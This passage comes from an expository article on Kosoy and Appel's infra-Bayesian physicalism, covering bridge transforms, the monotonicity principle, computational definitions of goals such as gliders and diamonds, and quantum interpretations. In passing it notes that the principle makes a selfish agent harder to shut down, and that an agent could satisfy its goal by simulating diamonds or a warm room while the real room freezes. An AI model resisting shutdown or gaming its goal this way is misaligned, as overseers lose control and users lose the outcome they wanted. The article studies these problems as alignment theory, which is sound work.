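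The loss went down, and Kosoy and Appel prove that refinement never raises the loss of a fixed policy. If the agent takes the bridge transform of the finer hypothesis and then forgets the finer detail, every remaining contribution was already in the transform of the coarser hypothesis. The worst case over this smaller set cannot be worse. A similar result holds when the agent keeps the same physical states but narrows its set of distributions. For example, an agent might know only that a lamp is bright with probability 0.5 for output 0 and with some probability between 0.5 and 0.8 for output 1. Its worst-case loss is 1, because the two distributions might be the same. If it learns that the probability for output 1 is 0.8, the loss falls to 0.7.

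Refinement can still change which policy is best. Suppose the agent can switch on either this lamp or a second one, which is bright with probability 0.25 for output 0 and 0.75 for output 1, and the physical state records which lamp it chose. The second lamp has an overlap of 0.5. Under the coarse theory, the agent should choose the second lamp, because its loss is 0.5 and the first lamp's is 0.7. If the finer theory reveals nothing new about the second lamp, the agent should choose the first instead, because its loss is now 0.1. This change is sensible because the agent has learned that the first lamp depends on the program much more than it knew.

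Kosoy told Filan that her agents are always trying to find refinements that would reduce their loss. A finer description reduces the loss only if the new details depend on the program. With the growing coastline, by contrast, an agent could reach its target by buying a better map. Suppose the new theory adds a fair coin next to the lamp, so that each state splits into a version with heads and a version with tails. The four probabilities are 0.25 each for output 0, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for output 1, so the overlap is still 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the manifest facts do not change if the new details depend on the program only through the coarse state, so a fixed goal keeps its value when its agent learns only irrelevant details.

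The same theorem explains why extra copies of a computation often don't change the manifest facts. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine a server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, and doubted that anyone could say whether this was one copy of a program or two. If one server displays the output without error, a second server that always matches it depends on the program only through the first, so adding it changes nothing. But unreliable copies can matter, because together they are better evidence about the output. Two lamps of the original kind that flicker independently have an overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.7 for one lamp.

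Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform is continuous when there are finitely many physical states, so a small error in the physical hypothesis changes the result only slightly. This is not true of continuous state spaces. Suppose a lamp's brightness is 1 if the output is 0 and 1 + δ if the output is 1. The loss is 0 for every positive δ, because the two cases do not overlap, but it is 1 when δ is 0. Kosoy and Appel say that a weaker kind of continuity seems to hold in general, but it does not prevent this jump. Random noise in the brightness would smooth out the jump, since the two distributions would overlap more as δ shrank.

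None of these theorems covers a new theory that contradicts the old one. The agent might discover that the lamp is bright 65% of the time whatever the program outputs, and then its loss would rise from 0.7 to 1. Its goal would still have a value, which would have changed for a good reason.

### Averaging over rival theories

An agent that is unsure which theory is true has to combine several hypotheses, and the result depends on whether it does so before or after applying the bridge transform. Suppose one hypothesis has the lamp on exactly when the output is 1, and another has it on exactly when the output is 0. Under either one, anyone who knew the hypothesis could read the output from the lamp, so the program is realized and the loss is 0. If the agent mixes the hypotheses equally before applying the bridge transform, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 for either output. The lamp then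 gives no information about the output, and the worst-case loss is 1.

This is why Kosoy and Appel average last. They also prove that the order makes no difference if the hypotheses have no physical states in common. For example, a state in an atomic theory is not a state in a quantum theory, so each state belongs to only one hypothesis, and mixing the hypotheses loses no information.

A policy's expected loss is then the average of its losses under each theory, weighted by the theories' probabilities. If the agent gives the coarse lamp theory a probability of 0.6 and the finer one 0.4, its expected loss from using the lamp is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. The agent can add a third theory without recalculating its losses under the other two or comparing their physical states.

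### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program but never that it does not. If a triple (y, α, x) passes the test, so does the triple with α replaced by any subset that still contains y. When the lamp is always on, for example, α = {0, 1} passes, but so does {0} when the output is 0 and {1} when it is 1. Kosoy told Filan that, for all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people.

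Because the agent judges by the worst case, it cannot usefully prefer that a program not run. In the worst case the program is always running, whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel conclude that a loss function should never increase when more facts become manifest:

L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever α is a subset of α′.

This is called the monotonicity principle. Roughly, it means that running more computations is never worse. The agent in the earlier example that liked red and green rooms obeyed it, since its loss was lowest when it saw both and highest when it saw neither.

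Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent given a loss function that breaks the rule would act as if the loss of each set α were replaced by the highest loss among the sets α′ contained in α. Suppose designers want an agent to avoid a green room, so they set its loss to 0 for seeing only a red room and 1 for seeing both. The set for seeing both is contained in the set for seeing only red, so the agent would treat seeing only red as a loss of 1 and would not try to avoid the green room. An agent meant only to prevent a simulation of suffering would act as if its loss were 1 in every case. Like the agent that hunts witches in a world without them, it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

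The principle implies that, for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome and more copies of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about the wider world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and adding a disconnected world is never bad, however much its inhabitants suffer. Most people would disagree, and Kosoy told Filan that this is the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

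Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, which they list roughly from most to least plausible:

- People are not perfect physicalists, since evolution did not require them to be, so a theory of human preferences may need something more than physicalism.
- Something may be wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be sure that death is really the end. A preference for death over a terrible life could then reflect a belief about what follows death.
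- The principle may be correct, and we should accept what it implies.

Kosoy and Appel also ask how much harm would result if an AI learned a person's goal and then pursued the version that obeys the principle. The AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and a future worse than that, but they think something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. They see little incentive to do this unless the AI is looking for a compromise between several people. It could then make a separate world for each person, and Alice's might contain things that are atrocities by Bob's standards. They present this as a first estimate and warn that they may have missed other failures.

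### A version without the principle

In 2025, Marcus Ogren published a second version of the operation, the conservative bridge transform, and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. It starts from the original version, which Ogren calls liberal, but keeps only the contributions whose set α could not be any larger, together with what follows from them. If the lamp is always on, it keeps α = {0, 1} and drops {0} and {1}. The agent can then be certain that the program is not running, and can act on a preference for the program not to run.

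The conservative version keeps some useful properties. For example, if the agent replaces the physical states with the manifest facts and applies the transform again, it gets the same answer. It should, if the manifest facts already contain everything the physical world determines about programs.

The conservative transform does not keep the refinement property. Ogren gives a counterexample in a note to the post, with one possible physical state and two computational universes that differ in a program's output. If the agent has no idea which universe is correct, then under the transform nothing physical depends on the answer. If the agent narrows its belief to the first universe, then under the transform this fact is manifest. So the narrower belief allows a possibility that the broader one excluded. An agent whose loss is 1 if the program runs would go from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1 just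 by becoming certain of the output. This is less absurd than it may sound, because in Ogren's framework an agent can't be certain of a result unless something has computed it.

Refining the physical states can also raise the loss. Suppose a lamp is always on, but its colour, which only a finer theory describes, depends on the program. Under the conservative transform, the program counts as not running in the coarse theory but as running in the finer one. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel predicted that a fix of this kind would be incompatible with both sorts of refinement, and they expected it to make learning harder.

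This affects only goals that break the monotonicity principle. For a goal that obeys it, the worst case always has as few manifest facts as possible, and the conservative transform keeps exactly those cases. Both versions therefore give a loss of 0.7 for the coarse lamp and 0.1 for the finer one. For a goal such as preventing suffering, a loss that rises with new discoveries seems right. Someone who learns that a harmless object has been running a simulation of a person in pain should think the world is worse than they thought.

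Premise 4 depends on which of the two versions of the bridge transform is used, because they give different answers about what an always-on lamp establishes. Ogren proposes listing the properties a bridge transform should have and trying to prove that only one operation has them all. He considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap, since nobody has yet proved how quickly such an agent would learn to act well.

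Premise 4 must also hold for quantum physics. This is difficult because hypotheses in the 2021 theory assign probabilities to definite physical states, which quantum mechanics does not straightforwardly do. Kosoy told Filan about a possible solution. In it, every measurable quantity has an outcome, and the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement results, gives the distribution for each quantity separately. The hypothesis leaves the correlations between quantities completely open, and the agent assumes the worst case, in which the fewest computations are running. Kosoy believed that this would reproduce the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, but outside some simple cases she had only sketched the proof at the time. Ogren points to a later post with worked examples and notes that several of its proofs use the monotonicity principle, so they would need further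 work to apply to the conservative version.

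## Goals about gliders and diamonds built from computations

According to Premise 5, designers can state what an agent values as facts about computations. This is easiest to test with goals about objects that have exact mathematical definitions, such as gliders in the Game of Life. Each cell on the game's grid is on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Kosoy and Appel construct a loss function for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible.

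### Pieces of history

The construction starts with an ordinary loss function L on complete histories of the grid, which give the state of every cell at every step. For example, L might decrease as the number of gliders increases. The agent can't apply L directly, because its hypotheses describe a physical world that may contain no grid. It has to work out which parts of a history the world runs, using only α, the set of computational universes compatible with the physical world.

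Each relevant program takes a particular pattern of cells and calculates the state of the middle cell some number of steps later. That state depends on a 3×3 square of cells for one step ahead and a 9×9 square for four steps ahead. The agent's list has a separate program for every possible pattern.

Kosoy and Appel then consider finite pieces of history, which give states to some cells at some times and leave the rest blank. A piece is admissible if it meets two conditions:

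1. If it contains a cell at some time, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it.
2. Each cell has the state that the programs calculate from the earlier cells, and these outputs are manifest facts.

A piece with a single cell at time 4 must therefore include 9 cells at time 3, 25 at time 2, 49 at time 1 and 81 at time 0, for a total of 165 cells. The second condition covers jumps of every length, so the cell at time 4 needs four manifest facts, one for each earlier time.

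An admissible piece leaves most of the history blank. The agent fills in the blanks in whatever way gives the highest loss, then gives the world the loss of its best piece:

Loss(α) = min over admissible pieces h of (max over complete histories g that agree with h of L(g)).

The agent gets no credit for anything the world doesn't run, because the completion is worst-case. The function takes a minimum, so one good run is enough, however many bad runs the world also contains. Kosoy has said that she and Appel could have summed values over programs instead, but the minimum seemed less extreme. The function also obeys the monotonicity principle, since additional manifest facts can make more pieces admissible but never fewer.

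### One cell that flips

A much smaller example is an automaton with a single cell that has no neighbours and flips at every step. The history runs from time 0 to time 2, and L is 0 if the cell is on at time 2 and 1 if it is off. L is 0 only if the cell starts on, so the agent wants the history on, off, on.

T₁(s) is the state one step after s, and T₂(s) is the state two steps after s. The piece on, off, on is admissible if T₁(on) = off, T₁(off) = on and T₂(on) = on are all manifest. The table shows what happens when some of these facts are missing.

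| Manifest facts | Longest admissible piece that starts with "on" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three | on, off, on | 0 |
| T₁(on) = off and T₁(off) = on | on, off | 1 |
| T₁(on) = off | on, off | 1 |
| T₂(on) = on | on | 1 |
| None | on | 1 |

If only the first step is manifest, the agent has the piece (on, off) and must fill in time 2. The completion doesn't have to follow the flipping rule, so the worst one is (on, off, off), which has a loss of 1.

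The state at time 0 never needs a program because nothing comes before it, so the piece that contains only "on" at time 0 is admissible in every world, including an empty one. If L rewarded the cell for being on at time 0, the agent's loss would be 0 whatever it did. A patch of grid full of gliders at time 0 is also always admissible, so the designers of a glider-loving agent must write L so that gliders at time 0 don't affect the loss.

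The two-step fact is needed, even though two flips obviously return the cell to its original state, because the agent's list treats T₂(on) as a separate program whose output could be anything until something in the world depends on it. This separation matters in the Game of Life. A 3×3 square has only 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so if single steps were enough, a world that computed those 512 results would make every lawful history admissible, including those with gliders. There are 2⁸¹ four-step programs, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and a world is unlikely to run them all by accident.

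This protection seems to depend on what the agent is unsure of. If all its hypotheses include the rule that two steps are the same as one step taken twice, then the 512 results also determine the longer calculations, and the small table is again enough. Kosoy and Appel's agents treat any fact built into a hypothesis as manifest, so the designers would have to keep this rule from being built into the agent's hypotheses.

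The fourth row of the table applies to a case in Aguirre's short story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, in which a djinn wants a simulated human to suffer. The djinn finds a way to compute the human's state at any moment without the steps in between, and wonders whether a human simulated with a tenth of the steps suffers a tenth as much. Under Kosoy and Appel's conditions, a simulation that jumps from time 0 to time 2 has no admissible piece that reaches time 2, because the piece must include time 1 and the facts that lead there. Skipping steps therefore does nothing to achieve the djinn's goal. This result follows from the definition and doesn't establish whether a person would feel anything.

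### Switches and fields

The same loss function applies to worlds that have no objects in common. Suppose that under one hypothesis the world contains a mechanical switch, which starts in the up position and follows the flipping rule at each tick. Its position at each tick has to match the outputs of T₁ and T₂. With the correct outputs, the switch goes up, down, up, and only computational universes with all three facts are compatible with this sequence, so the loss is 0.

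Under another hypothesis, the world consists of a field and has no switches. The field's strength in some small region is high, then low, then high, and depends on the same programs in the same way. The set α is the same, so the loss is again 0. An agent that had not yet worked out the programs' outputs would have to consider other cases too, but these would also be the same for the switch and the field.

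The agent never has to match "up" to "high" or decide which of them means "on". If the switch jammed after its first move, nothing would depend on the later programs, and the loss would be 1. The goal is therefore defined in both worlds and stable between them. It is also faithful if the designers only wanted something, somewhere, to follow the flipping rule.

### Does the agent count gliders?

Kosoy and Appel describe their agent as maximizing the number of gliders, but it isn't clear that their loss function can count them. A program's input is a pattern of cells without its position on the grid, so two gliders far apart need exactly the same programs as one.

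Suppose the world runs a single glider, with the empty cells around it, for 1,000 steps. The longest programs involved read squares 2,001 cells wide. A history with a million gliders, each 3,000 cells from the next, never has two gliders in one square, so it needs only facts that the single glider has already made manifest. The piece with a million gliders is therefore admissible, and the agent will take it as its best. A world that really ran a million such gliders would have no lower loss.

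Gliders close enough together do need new programs, because one square then contains several of them. The designers could therefore write L to count only the gliders in one bounded region, and only at times late enough for the square around each glider to include the others. Counting would then work inside that region, but an extra copy outside it would still be worth nothing. This agrees with Kosoy's general view that the number of copies of a computation is not well defined, but someone who wanted a great many gliders might reasonably object to getting only one.

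### Choosing a theory that defines diamond

Kosoy and Appel think the same method would work for diamonds, because a theory of physics is mathematically similar to a cellular automaton. The designers pick a theory in which it is possible to say how much diamond a history contains. The agent then checks whether the programs that the world runs simulate a history with diamond in it. (A theory with randomness in its laws needs a further extension, which Kosoy and Appel leave open.)

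Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, which sets out the original goal, gives a possible L. It defines a carbon atom as a nucleus of six protons with any number of neutrons, so a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The utility of a history is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others. The article measures each atom's time along its own path through spacetime, so putting diamonds on a fast ship doesn't increase the total.

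This definition is structural, and it needs a theory that contains nuclei and chemical bonds. Designers could instead start from everyday physics and define diamond by its properties, for example as a transparent solid with a certain density and hardness. Kosoy and Appel point out that the two definitions might agree in our universe but pick out different materials in others. They compare this with Twin Earth, Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. Putnam held that this liquid is not water, although nobody could tell the difference by looking or drinking.

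A twin diamond would be as hard and bright as ours but contain no carbon. An agent with the everyday definition would want to make more of it, while an agent with the structural definition would see no value in it. Kosoy and Appel say that neither is the right one, and that this is simply a matter of definition.

The choice can also matter on Earth. In lonsdaleite, a mineral found in some meteorites, each carbon atom has four carbon neighbours, as in diamond, but the arrangement is hexagonal. Lonsdaleite passes Arbital's test, though a jeweller might not accept it as diamond. Designers unsure which definition to use could compute a loss under each and use the higher one, so that only a world satisfying both would score well. Either way, the designers decide in advance, and the agent needs no new value judgment when its model of physics changes.

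Kosoy and Appel expect human values to work in much the same way. They suggest that our brains contain an implicit "theory of people" that could play the role of the theory of physics, since most of what people care about involves other people and their relationships. Nobody has written that theory down, so for now the claim is an analogy.

### Simulated diamonds

The world can run the programs that define diamond without containing any diamond in the usual sense. A computer that simulates a carbon crystal step by step in the defining theory makes the same facts manifest as an actual crystal would, so the agent gives both the same loss.

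Kosoy accepts this, and told Filan that if a program simulates a universe with a lot of paperclips in it, a physicalist paperclip maximizer wants that program to run. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying view as holding that a thing exists if the universe runs the right computation, anywhere and in any way. The computation could even run on the agent's own computer, so an agent that planned its diamond factory by simulating the crystals in full detail would achieve part of its goal before it built anything.

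Most people who asked for diamonds would say that the agent had not given them what they wanted. Arbital's article states that the goal is diamond material, and it accepts a crisp definition only if the designers are sure that the highest score won't go to something most people would refuse to call a diamond. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, a warehouse of computers running crystal simulations might get that score.

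Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, argues that a computer can simulate a furnace's causal structure but cannot implement it, because heating is a dynamical property and not a computational one. By the same reasoning, a simulated diamond would not count as a diamond, since hardness and weight also seem to be dynamical properties. Harnad applies the argument to minds as well, so he would also reject computational definitions of most human values.

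Chalmers disagrees with him about minds, but his argument does little to help define diamonds by computations. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* argues that having a mind is an "organizational invariant", a property that a system keeps through any change that preserves the pattern of interaction among its parts. A mind would therefore survive if its neurons were replaced by silicon chips that interacted in the same way. Chalmers says that most properties, such as flying and digestion, are not like this. A chip that reproduces the interactions among a stomach's parts does not digest anything. Being a diamond is surely like digestion in this respect, because the definition of a diamond includes what its parts are made of. If Chalmers is right, goals about people may satisfy premise 5 while goals about diamonds do not. Diamonds, the standard example, would then be harder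 for Kosoy and Appel than people, the case that matters most.

In his later work on virtual reality, *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, and that life in a virtual world can have roughly the same sort of value as life outside one. He counts a virtual calculator as a real calculator because it really calculates. It doesn't follow that a virtual diamond is a real diamond. On his account it is a real digital object, which wouldn't satisfy an agent that wanted carbon.

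Critics have attacked even this limited claim. Champagne argues in *The Virtual Isn't Real* that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger. He adds that virtual things depend on machines, which all eventually fail, whereas ordinary reality is what would be left after the last machine stopped. Beisbart argues in *Virtual Realism* (2019) that if Chalmers is right about virtual reality, his view should extend to the objects in scientific computer simulations. Most readers will probably see that as a reason to doubt the view. Kosoy and Appel's definition does extend to simulated objects, and it goes further by counting a chemist's simulated crystal as diamond, not just as a real digital object. Chalmers replied to Beisbart and others in *The Virtual as the Digital* by clarifying what he means by digital objects and data structures.

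A more detailed definition of diamond gives the agent less reason to simulate diamonds instead of making them. If diamonds are defined by a theory of atoms, a diamond in a video game doesn't count, because it is a picture with a few numbers attached and no program works out how its atoms move. A simulation that did work this out would count, but a one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, and any computer we know how to build would use far more than one atom to keep track of each simulated atom. Making a large diamond may therefore be the most efficient way to run its physics. If diamonds are instead defined in everyday terms, as lumps with a handful of properties, a single chip could hold a great many simulated ones. Even under the detailed definition, the agent would still accept a simulation if it took fewer resources than a real diamond.

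### Requiring the outermost world

Designers probably can't repair the goal by requiring the diamonds to exist in the outermost world, the one that isn't running inside anything else. Filan asked Kosoy about two worlds. World A runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical universe, and World B runs on classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that her loss functions can't really distinguish the two. If both worlds run the same programs, they have the same y and α, and so the same loss. For the same reason, an agent with such a loss function can't prefer chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum.

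The designers could instead penalize worlds that run a program for a machine simulating diamonds. This penalty violates the monotonicity principle, so they would need Ogren's conservative bridge transform. They would also have to describe every kind of machine that could simulate diamonds. The agent would then want to stop a chemist from simulating a crystal, even if there were many real diamonds nearby.

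Kosoy questions whether a goal should require diamonds to be in the outermost world. Perhaps everything we know runs inside something else, such as a simulation on quantum strings, and she sees no reason why learning this should change how much anyone likes trees or happy people. The argument is strongest when applied to the agent. Suppose it became convinced that our universe runs on a machine in some larger one. If its goal required the outermost world, every diamond it could make would become worthless, and it would be in the same position as the agent that hunts witches. One loss function can score both switches and fields because it ignores what the lower level is made of, and simulated diamonds count for the same reason. A physical carbon atom consists of quantum fields, and a simulated one consists of voltages in a chip. In both cases, α records only that something at a lower level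 depends on the program.

People who object to simulated diamonds usually only want diamonds in the world where they live, whatever that world runs on. *Book Review Reality by David Chalmers*, a forum post, makes a similar point about a virtual castle. To someone who controls the server, the castle is a short list of coordinates, and treating it as a vast stone building would be a mistake. But someone who can't reach anything outside the simulation can change the castle only from within, and to that person it is as real as any castle.

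Kosoy and Appel's framework can express something close to this. In another of their loss functions, each state of the history determines what the agent observes, and the agent's actions help determine the next state. A piece of history is admissible only if the world also runs the agent's program on those observations. An isolated simulation of a crystal therefore doesn't count toward the goal, because the agent isn't in it. But the requirement doesn't exclude a simulation that includes both the diamonds and a copy of the agent looking at them. Kosoy and Appel say that an agent which simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation, so their agent would count those diamonds as part of its own world.

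The designers could greatly increase the computation such a simulation needs by writing L so that diamonds count only in histories that begin like our early universe and last for billions of years. Under the first condition on pieces, any simulation would then have to include everything that could have affected each diamond since the start of the history, which is far more than a machine inside our universe could plausibly compute. But the defining theory would have to cover cosmology as well as chemistry, so much more in it could turn out to be wrong.

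## When the theory behind the goal is false or only approximate

Designers who define a goal by computations have to choose a theory to define it with, and that theory may be wrong. Suppose they want an agent to keep a room warm and, as in de Blanc's example, think of temperature as the motion of classical atoms. They give the agent a list of programs that take an arrangement of atoms, apply Newton's laws and output where an atom will be some time later. They then construct a loss function as Kosoy and Appel did for gliders. But the actual room consists of quantum fields.

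### The same score for every policy

If nothing in the world depends on the outputs of these programs, the only admissible pieces of history are arrangements of atoms at time 0. The agent has to fill in everything after that in the worst possible way, so its loss is the function's maximum, say 1. The loss is the same whether the agent turns on the heating or opens the windows, so the goal is still defined but gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

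De Blanc's agent has a more obvious problem, because its utility function is undefined for quantum states and it must resolve the crisis before it can plan. Kosoy and Appel's agent can keep planning with a goal that no longer distinguishes between plans. Designers could check for this by comparing the losses of the best and worst policies under each hypothesis. If the two losses are almost equal under the most probable hypothesis, the goal is probably empty there.

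An agent with an empty goal may still act on the small probability that its old theory is true, as the agent that hunts witches does. But a classical hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments may describe a very strange world, as in the AIXI-atomic example, so the actions the agent favours might not warm the actual room.

A capable agent could do better by building a computer that simulates a warm room with Newton's laws. The computer would run the programs on the list, so it could bring the loss close to 0 while the actual room froze. Simulations were already a problem for goals about diamonds, but an actual diamond also counted and might have been easier to make. When the defining theory is false, actual objects don't count.

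### Theories that are nearly right

Newton's laws are a good approximation for many purposes, so it seems too harsh to give the room no credit. De Blanc's method handles approximation better than the glider construction, because it needs only the closest available match, while the glider construction needs an exact one. Suppose a Newtonian program outputs an atom's position to ten digits, and the quantum calculation that the world runs agrees with only the first four. If the agent's hypothesis includes this relationship, the first four digits are manifest facts but the other six are not, so the piece of history is inadmissible.

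The designers could ask for positions to only four digits. But a position near a rounding boundary may round up in one theory and down in the other, and each collision in a gas magnifies small differences. The two theories will soon predict different positions for individual atoms, although they still agree on the temperature.

Errors add up quickly. Suppose a goal requires the world to run n programs, each with two possible outputs, and each program has its own lamp that shows its output correctly 90% of the time. The agent's loss is 0 if all the programs are running and 1 otherwise. The bridge transform then gives a worst-case loss of 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ), capped at 1.

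| Number of programs | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.94 |
| 7 or more | 1 |

With seven lamps, the chance that all of them are right is less than one half. Whatever pattern the lamps show, the wrong sets of outputs would together produce it more often than the right set, so in the worst case some program always makes no difference. If each lamp were right 99% of the time, the loss would reach 1 at 69 programs, but a history of a glider or a warm room needs far more.

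Random errors are not always fatal, because the world often contains more than one record of a program's output. If ten independent lamps showed each program's output, the overlap for a single program would fall from 0.2 to about 0.002. Extra records don't help where the theory is systematically wrong, because the world then depends on something other than the program's output.

Kosoy and Appel expect a defining theory to be incomplete, so they leave part of its behaviour open. At each step, "nature" chooses a value and a program calculates the next state from it. Designers could use these choices to absorb small errors. A reader asked for evidence that this would turn a rough model of physics into a loss function. The question is fair because more histories are lawful under a looser theory, and simpler programs can produce them. In the extreme case, nature chooses every state freely and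 the programs only copy its choices, so a very simple device could run a history of a warm room.

Probabilistic theories are harder still, and Kosoy and Appel say they are unsure how to handle them. Suppose that a cell turns on with probability 0.01 at each step, and the agent wants it to be on. If a world runs a program that calculates this probability, that establishes only that the cell might turn on. If the agent counts every possible history as real, its best piece will always be one in which the cell turned on, so the goal is achieved whatever happens. If it counts none of them, the goal is empty.

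There seems to have been little progress on this since 2021. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy wrote that she had not made much progress on its open problems, though she had not found any new ones. She and Appel later updated their list of research directions with notes pointing to solutions for quantum mechanics and the monotonicity principle, but the entry on stochastic theories has no such note.

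### Building a hypothesis from a quantum state

Quantum mechanics replaced the classical theory of atoms. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2024 post, works out the approach to quantum mechanics that Kosoy described to Filan. Kosoy posed the question that led to the post and contributed several of its main ideas.

One existing approach averages the agent's loss over the branches of a quantum universe, weighting each branch by the Born rule. The agent must choose a set of branches and a way to describe their states, and its expected loss generally depends on that choice. The method in the 2024 post is meant to avoid this choice.

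In the post's model, an agent is a policy and a memory tape. At each step it measures its environment, records the result and its action on the tape, and acts on the environment. The agent and the environment evolve together under the ordinary quantum law, without the collapse to a single result that happens at each measurement in the Copenhagen interpretation. A measurement with two possible results therefore leaves the tape in a superposition of two records.

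The post constructs the hypothesis in four steps:

1. The computational universes are the agent's possible policies, and the agent is completely uncertain which one it follows.
2. For each policy, the Born rule gives a distribution of outcomes for every quantity that someone could measure on the agent and environment together, at any time.
3. A physical state assigns an outcome to each of these quantities. The hypothesis allows every joint distribution that gives each quantity its Born-rule distribution, whatever the correlations between them. If two quantities were both like fair coins, for example, they might always agree, always disagree or be independent.
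4. The agent applies the bridge transform to each finite collection of quantities. A larger collection is a refinement of a smaller one, so adding quantities can only shrink the set of possibilities. The agent keeps the possibilities that survive in every collection.

### Which copies of the agent exist

The world contains a copy of the agent that saw a given series of results if something physical depends on what the agent does after seeing them. The post's smallest example uses a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states. The agent measures it once, gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then takes one of two actions. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, only one result occurs, so with probability 1/2 no copy of the agent sees 0.

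The bridge transform gives a lower figure, because it considers measurements of the agent and the qubit together. One of these has two outcomes, and their probabilities depend on what the agent does after seeing 0:

| Outcome of the joint measurement | If the agent takes the first action after seeing 0 | If it takes the second action after seeing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 |

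Outcome A is possible only if the agent takes the first action after seeing 0, so it reveals the decision of the copy that saw 0. If the agent's policy is to take the first action, the probability that this copy is missing is at most 1/3. Nobody has to perform the measurement, since the hypothesis covers every measurable quantity. When the agent takes all these quantities into account, the bound of 1/3 falls to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13. Another joint measurement shows that the copy that saw 0 and the copy that saw 1 both exist with a probability of at least 1/2. The post therefore describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation.

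The main theorem limits how far this can depart from the Copenhagen interpretation. For an event with Born probability p, the highest probability that no copy of the agent sees it is at least 1 − √(p(2 − p)) and at most 1 − p, the Copenhagen value.

| Born probability of the event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The two interpretations agree closely about events that are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, but may differ a good deal about other events.

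A second theorem shows that if the agent can always get from any state of its environment to any other, the lowest average loss per step it can achieve over a long period is almost the same in the Copenhagen and physicalist interpretations. This fails when the first observation determines all later losses. Suppose an agent loses nothing if it first reads 0 and loses 1 at every step if it first reads 1. Over 1,000 steps, its expected loss is 500 in the Copenhagen interpretation but about 134 in the physicalist one, because Kosoy and Appel's loss function for a selfish agent counts only the best-off copy.

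The post also considers Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle inside a lab and Wigner then measures the whole lab. If the friend takes the same action whatever she sees, Wigner's result is certain under the ordinary quantum law. If she believes that her measurement collapsed the state, she will instead expect two results with a probability of 1/2 each. When she cares about Wigner's result, the best policy can depend on which prediction she uses, and the physicalist agent chooses the policy that fits the ordinary quantum law.

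All this assumes the Born rule. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) asks whether the rule is compatible with computationalism if the physics contains only the quantum law, and leaves the answer open. If they are incompatible, the paper suggests changing the physics before giving up computationalism, for example by adding hidden variables to the many-worlds theory. Unlike a physicist, an agent whose goal is a function of y and α cannot give up computationalism, whatever it learns about physics.

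### Would a temperature goal survive?

The 2024 model cannot represent a goal about the temperature of a room, because its only programs are the agent's own decisions. It can represent a goal about thermometer readings, which the agent observes, but that brings back the problem of sensor tampering. The post describes a more realistic version with a much larger list of programs, one of which might check whether the eleventh decimal place of some quantum probability is a 7. According to the post, translating ordinary goals into this form may be difficult.

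In the larger version, whether the goal survives would depend on the theory used to define it. A definition in terms of the paths of classical atoms would be empty, for the reasons above. A definition in terms of quantum fields would also be empty if quantum field theory turned out to be false.

A theory of heat looks more promising. Its programs would calculate the temperature of each part of the room, to three digits, from the temperatures a moment earlier. The Born rule applies to the energy of each part, and a room contains about 10²⁷ molecules, so random fluctuations affect only about the fourteenth digit. The errors that ruined the seven lamps would be negligible. Temperature is also approximately a natural latent, which helps explain why a theory can predict it without mentioning atoms. The goal would probably survive if the agent's hypotheses connected the heat programs to the quantum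 ones, though nobody has proved this.

The disadvantage of such a coarse theory is that a small chip could run it, as with the everyday definition of diamond. Designers would have to weigh this against the greater risk that a detailed theory is false, without knowing what the next theory of physics will be.

### The model that people start with

De Blanc ended his paper by suggesting that researchers find out how humans reinterpret their values when their ontology changes. Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) argues that people mostly don't reinterpret them. Their everyday model divides the world into the self, other people and "dumb matter". In this model, a person's pain is like a label attached to that person, and selfishness only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the others. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description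 of itself before it could be selfish.

According to Dai, people who learn physics keep their everyday model and its values, and use the new formulas only in limited circumstances. One commenter reported having no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Dai considers this method rather clever because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. But he doubts that it would work in a future where people have unusual kinds of minds, exist as huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. Even today, the everyday model does not settle when a fetus can feel pain, or which animals can.

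Dai also thinks people may be too quick to dismiss nihilism. Because evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, there may be no way to translate our values into the terms of physics that is principled enough to satisfy us. A commenter replied that the problem has too few constraints, so there should be plenty of solutions. Even if so, the choice among those translations could still be arbitrary, which was part of Dai's point.

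### Rescuing a utility function

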